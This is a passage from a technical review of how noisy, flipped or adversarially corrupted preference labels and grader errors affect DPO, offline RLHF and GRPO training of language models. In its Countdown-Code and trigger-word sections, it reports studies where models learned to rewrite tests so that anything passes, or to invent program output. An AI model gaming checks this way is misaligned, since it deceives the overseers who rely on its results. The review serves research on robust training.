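π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where π_ref is a reference model, usually the result of supervised fine-tuning. Here β is the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference model, so it is the reciprocal of the β in weighted imitation. Solving for the reward gives β log(π*/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. If people prefer one response to another with probability σ(difference in reward), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), that term cancels, and a learner can fit the policy without a separate reward model. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is −log σ(h), where

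h = β [log(π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x))].

The margin h measures how far the policy has moved towards the preferred response. A correctly labelled pair pushes h up with a gradient of size σ(−h), while a flipped pair pushes it down with a gradient of size σ(h). The two are equal at h = 0, but flipped pairs gain influence as the model learns the correct order. At h = 3 the gradients are 0.047 for a correct pair and 0.953 for a flipped one, so one flipped pair cancels about 20 correct ones.

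When the same two responses are compared many times and a fraction ε of the comparisons are flipped, the DPO loss is lowest at h = log((1 − ε)/ε). In the one-state example, the clone chooses A with probability 0.9. With the clone as the reference model and β = 1, DPO chooses A with probability 0.955 if 30% of the comparisons are flipped and 0.79 if 70% are. With 70% flipped and β = 0.1, a common setting, the probability is only about 0.002. A small β lets the model learn more from the comparisons but protects it less when most of them are wrong.

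Real datasets rarely compare the same two responses many times, so nothing in the data directly contradicts a flipped label, and a large network can fit each one individually.

Two simple variants of the loss try to prevent this. Write ℓ(h) for −log σ(h), with h now measured in the recorded order, and suppose we know ε. Label smoothing uses

(1 − ε)ℓ(h) + εℓ(−h),

which stops rewarding the model for raising the margin above log((1 − ε)/ε), or 2.2 at ε = 0.1. The other variant uses

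[(1 − ε)ℓ(h) − εℓ(−h)] / (1 − 2ε),

whose average over random flips equals the loss on clean labels. At ε = 0.3 the two terms have weights of 1.75 and −0.75, so the correction also amplifies sampling noise, and at ε = 0.5 it breaks down. Both variants assume that flips occur at random. If annotators always prefer the longer response when the shorter one is better, neither formula has any way to tell those labels from correct ones.

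*Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) flipped up to 40% of the preference labels in safety training and evaluated the models on clean data. DPO's win rate fell markedly as more labels were flipped. Robust variants reduced this drop but still deteriorated at high flip rates. The paper's best method held up better than all of them, but it takes part of its signal from an external reward model that the flips did not affect, so its success is partly evidence for having a second, cleaner source of labels.

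### Coverage and corrupted comparisons

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, first released in 2024, prove what a learner can guarantee when an attacker chooses the corruption. The setting is the one that Zhang and colleagues used for corrupted rewards, with d features, H steps per episode and a fraction ε of the records corrupted, except that each record is now a pair of trajectories with a preference. The attacker may change either. The general method has three parts:

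1. Fit a reward model to the comparisons by trimmed maximum likelihood. Keep the share 1 − ε of comparisons that the current model explains best, refit the model to those, and repeat until the fit hardly improves.
2. Build a set of reward functions that are consistent with the fit.
3. Look for a policy that does well under the least favourable of these functions, using an offline algorithm that itself tolerates corruption.

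If 10 of 100 comparisons between A and B are flipped and ε is 0.1, the trimming removes exactly those 10. If the 10 were instead honest votes for B, it would remove them too and exaggerate the preference for A. Like the other guarantees for chosen corruption, this one requires the learner to know ε.

Coverage determines how quickly the guarantee worsens as ε grows. The table shows the dependence on ε alone, without constants or powers of H and d.

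| Coverage assumption | Factor | At ε = 1% | At ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| uniform: the data cover every direction of the feature space | ε exp(√log(1/ε)) | 0.086 | 0.002 |
| bounded generalised coverage ratio | √ε | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| low relative condition number | the fourth root of ε | 0.32 | 0.10 |

The last two assumptions both require the data to cover what a good policy would do, but not everything. With uniform coverage, the learner can skip the set of reward functions and optimise the fitted reward directly. With a low relative condition number, it has to run the robust offline algorithm about H^(3/2)d⁵/ε³ times, or about three trillion times for 10 steps (H), 10 features (d) and 1% corruption (ε). The method for the generalised coverage ratio needs far fewer runs.

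The reward model learns from the difference between the two trajectories in a pair, so preference data, unlike ordinary reward data, must also cover these differences. If both responses in every pair are polite, the comparisons cannot be used to estimate how much people value politeness. A few corrupted pairs in which only one response is polite could then determine the estimate.

### Reinforcement learning with a noisy grader

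Most recent experiments on false rewards in language models concern reinforcement learning with automatic graders. The standard algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives response i the advantage

(rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training subtracts the mean label from each response's label to get its advantage, then raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers that of the others. Suppose the grader accepts correct responses with probability t and incorrect ones with probability f. If its errors are random, the expected label is f + (t − f) × true reward. Subtracting the mean removes the constant f, so the signal is proportional to t − f. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi's (2026) survey of 58 studies of grader errors, *Rate or Fate?*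 (2026) predicts learning when t − f is positive, aimless drift when it is zero and collapse when it is negative.

Filtered cloning depends on the ratio t/f and reinforcement learning on the difference t − f, where t and f are the rates at which a grader accepts correct and incorrect outputs. The better grader for one method can therefore be the worse grader for the other. A strict grader with t = 0.2 and f = 0.01 has a ratio of 20 and a difference of 0.19, while a generous one with t = 0.9 and f = 0.3 has a ratio of 3 and a difference of 0.6. If half the sampled outputs are correct (p = 0.5), 95% of the outputs the strict grader accepts are correct, compared with 75% for the generous grader, but the generous grader gives GRPO about three times the signal.

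GRPO also trains on rejected responses, which a filter discards. If two of four responses are correct and the grader accepts one of those two but rejects the other three responses, the rejected correct response gets an advantage of −0.58, the same as the two wrong ones, and the model learns to avoid it. In the GRPO runs of Zhou and colleagues, with t − f held equal, the grader that made more false rejections produced a larger gradient, which pushed the model away from programs that had passed. False acceptances may still do more harm by the end of training. Gupta and Joshi report final scores from *Rate or Fate?* of 16.0 with mostly false rejections and 14.6 with mostly false acceptances at t − f = 0.3, compared with 20.8 for a clean grader.

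Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems and flipped test results at random. When they flipped the results for an entire group at once, the score stayed within one point of the clean run's 89.0 at flip rates up to 20%, although the confidence interval at 20% allows for a loss of 2.9 points. The loss was two points at 30% and large from 40% upward.

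Flipping the rewards of individual responses did more damage than flipping those of whole groups. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 86.4 for individual flips, 89.1 for group flips and 90.0 for clean labels. One reason may be the effect on problems that the model cannot yet solve. If all eight responses are wrong, flipping the whole group gives them the same reward and therefore no advantage, but flipping one gives it an advantage of 2.65 and trains the model towards a wrong response.

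In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic grading errors on arithmetic problems. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, whose accuracy rose from about 20% to 90% with a correct grader. Moderate random errors mainly slowed learning. A grader that rejected correct answers in a common format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid the format. Even a grader that rejected every answer in English only delayed progress, and Qwen switched to answering in Chinese.

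Gupta and Joshi found lasting effects from a grader that accepted wrong answers containing a trigger word. Final accuracy was 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% for a clean grader. A response can begin with "Certainly" and still get the sum right, whereas "python" led the model to write code and invent its output. Egashira and colleagues found that, when a trigger was common from the start, the outcome depended on whether responses containing it had a higher or lower true reward than average.

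The grader's initial error rate predicted the final result poorly. A grader that accepted answers within a certain distance on either side of the correct one caused training to plateau. When Egashira and colleagues made it accept errors on only one side, the grader made fewer mistakes at the start, but the final result was worse.

Some systematic errors do little harm because the model cannot learn to exploit them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied false acceptances that occur naturally in a widely used set of code tests. Gupta and Joshi report that these false acceptances raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed held-out accuracy by only 0.20.

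In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined a set of supposedly wrong answer-key entries from earlier research, which had suggested that such errors were nearly harmless. They found that 16.4% of the entries were correct or could not safely be counted as wrong. They removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest, which were all mistakes the model itself had made. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark was 9 points lower than with correct answers, and no better than when the reward checked only the format.

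They also checked 600 human-written examples of translating questions into database queries and corrected the errors they found in 372 of them. Training on the uncorrected examples lowered accuracy by 5% to 12% across five base models.

When a grader's error rates are known, training can correct for them in much the same way as for flipped preferences. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, estimated how often a reward model was wrong and adjusted the advantages, which raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points on maths and 1.5 on code. Zhu and Kang tested a related correction and several other improved algorithms with half the answers wrong, and none clearly beat ordinary GRPO. The errors in their test depended on the question, whereas the corrections assume random errors.

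### Imitation and reinforcement learning with the same flawed grader

With a good grader, reinforcement learning can be well worth the extra resources it needs. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO with fine-tuning on accepted outputs, using the same counting problems and grader for both. GRPO scored 8.4 to 10.9 points higher on all three sets of prompts. The comparison did not vary the grader's accuracy.

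In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) show how the two methods respond to a flaw. Their task is an arithmetic puzzle presented as two program files, one for the solution and one for the test. A model can solve the puzzle or rewrite the test so that anything passes. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed. In about 1.2% of these, the model had cheated.

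Models fine-tuned on this set almost never cheated, as expected given that 98.8% of its examples were honest. Khalifa and colleagues then applied GRPO, using the same flawed test as the reward. Cheating by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B rose to between 80% and 90% of responses during training. When they removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning, and it solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly. Reinforcement learning had therefore amplified cheating that came from the few false acceptances in the fine-tuning set.

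In *HARDTESTGEN* (2025), weak code tests harmed both reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on selected programs. Reinforcement learning with an existing set of tests lowered overall performance, while stricter tests improved it. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on programs that passed the stricter tests slightly lowered its success on the first attempt but raised its success within five or ten attempts. Programs that failed those tests made a worse training set.

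### Results that depend on the base model

In the experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on the same cheating examples and almost never cheated, even after reinforcement learning. Without fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to cheat. But Llama models are not more robust in general. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.9% on MATH-500 with clean rewards and 72.0% with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they were flipped on 30%.

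In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) link such differences to what a model learned before reinforcement learning. Qwen models coped with wrong answer labels in maths and science. Performance fell once half the labels were wrong for Llama models in maths and for Qwen models on unfamiliar graph problems. Llama's training reward stayed about the same however many labels were wrong, which suggests that the model was memorising them. Further pretraining on maths, followed by supervised fine-tuning on explicit reasoning, enabled a small Llama model to learn from noisy rewards, which it had failed to do before.

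The choice of base model matters most when the reward contains no information. Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and Gupta and Joshi report that its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

One explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remaining text for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best, and inverted rewards made performance collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains in Qwen models to memorised shortcuts.

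Other researchers point to the training algorithm. GRPO usually limits how far one update can change a response's probability, and this clipping may favour responses that were already likely. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly increases or decreases the randomness of the model's outputs, and notes that studies with conflicting results used different response lengths, datasets and learning rates. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), the effect depends on whether the starting model can already produce useful behaviour from the prompt, since some random updates will then reinforce it.

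These explanations are compatible, and nobody has established how much each contributes. They all imply that an improvement on a familiar benchmark is weak evidence that a model learned from its rewards. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, so the tolerance for false rewards reported in this literature may be due as much to Qwen's pretraining as to reinforcement learning.
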